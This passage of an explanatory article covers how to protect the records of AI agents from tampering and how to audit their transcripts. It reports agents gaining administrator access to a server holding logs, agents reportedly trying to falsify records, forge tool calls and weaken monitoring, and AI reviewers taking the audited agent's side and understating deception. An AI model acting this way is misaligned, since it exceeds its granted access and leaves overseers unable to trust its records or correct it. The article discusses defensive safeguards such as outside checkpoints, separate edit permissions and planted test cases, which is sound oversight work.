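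This protection assumes that the agent will still be unable to reach the log months later. That is risky because within two weeks of the first messages, agents gained administrator access to the server that held them. If OpenAI had sent a witness a checkpoint of the messages every hour, the investigators could have compared the copy from 20 July with the earlier checkpoints and detected any change an agent made on the 19th to a message from the previous week. Checkpoints couldn't have restored the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July, but a full copy held by an outside body could have.

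It also assumes the entries are true when they arrive. To check this, an auditor needs a second record, like the ledger in the *Hearsay* study, and the agent must be unable to reach that record too.

### Treat the agent's text as untrusted

Security engineers call data *untrusted input* if an attacker might have chosen it. A program that handles such data should store and display it safely without acting on anything it contains. Rein wants companies to treat everything an agent produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input.

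Under the rule, an auditor can treat a sentence in a transcript as evidence that the agent wrote it, but not that it is true. If the agent in the email dispute writes "the manager has approved this", the auditor should look for the approval in the authorization server's log. An AI model that reviews transcripts should also treat their contents only as material to judge.

The rule depends on the auditor having another way to check the facts, which is rarely the case for an agent's motives. It also depends on the software for storing and reading transcripts having no serious flaws. That is hard to guarantee, as the bug in METR's transcript viewer showed.

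### Separate permission to act from permission to edit

An agent that sends emails needs permission to send them, and its harness needs permission to add log entries, but neither needs permission to change or delete old entries. The firm can give that permission to a separate account that only two staff members can use, and record every use of it elsewhere. If an entry is wrong, the harness can add a correction and leave the original, as accountants do.

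Protecting the record is harder for an AI company that uses agents to maintain its own software. An agent that repairs the logging service may need access to the code that writes the log, so a person should review its changes before they take effect. OpenAI has reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with their own records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网, the agents' reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in falsifying it.

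Separate permissions protect the log only if the agent can't obtain the other account's credentials and the staff who hold them are honest and careful. They wouldn't have prevented the loss of messages on 6 July, which OpenAI's own staff caused. A rule requiring staff to copy records before replacing a server would have prevented it.

### Use reviewers that don't share the agent's weaknesses

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

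Wijk and colleagues found that the AI reviewer often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to re-examine the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no sign that the reviewers had lied, but they doubt they would have noticed if they had.

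Some of the mistakes were unrelated to sympathy. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators came across some in follow-up analysis, then searched specifically for tampering and found many more.

A model from another company might have been less likely to favor the agents, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own premises. Models from different companies can also share weaknesses, because their developers use similar training data and methods. A simple program that compares two records wouldn't favor the agents, but it can't judge whether an agent was being deceptive.

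Whichever reviewer they use, auditors can test it by adding transcripts with known misconduct to the ones it reviews. If they add 50 and the reviewer catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar cases. This estimate is reliable only if real misconduct looks like the planted kind and the reviewer doesn't recognise the test. AISI's results make the second condition harder to rely on, so people should still read some of the transcripts that the reviewer clears.
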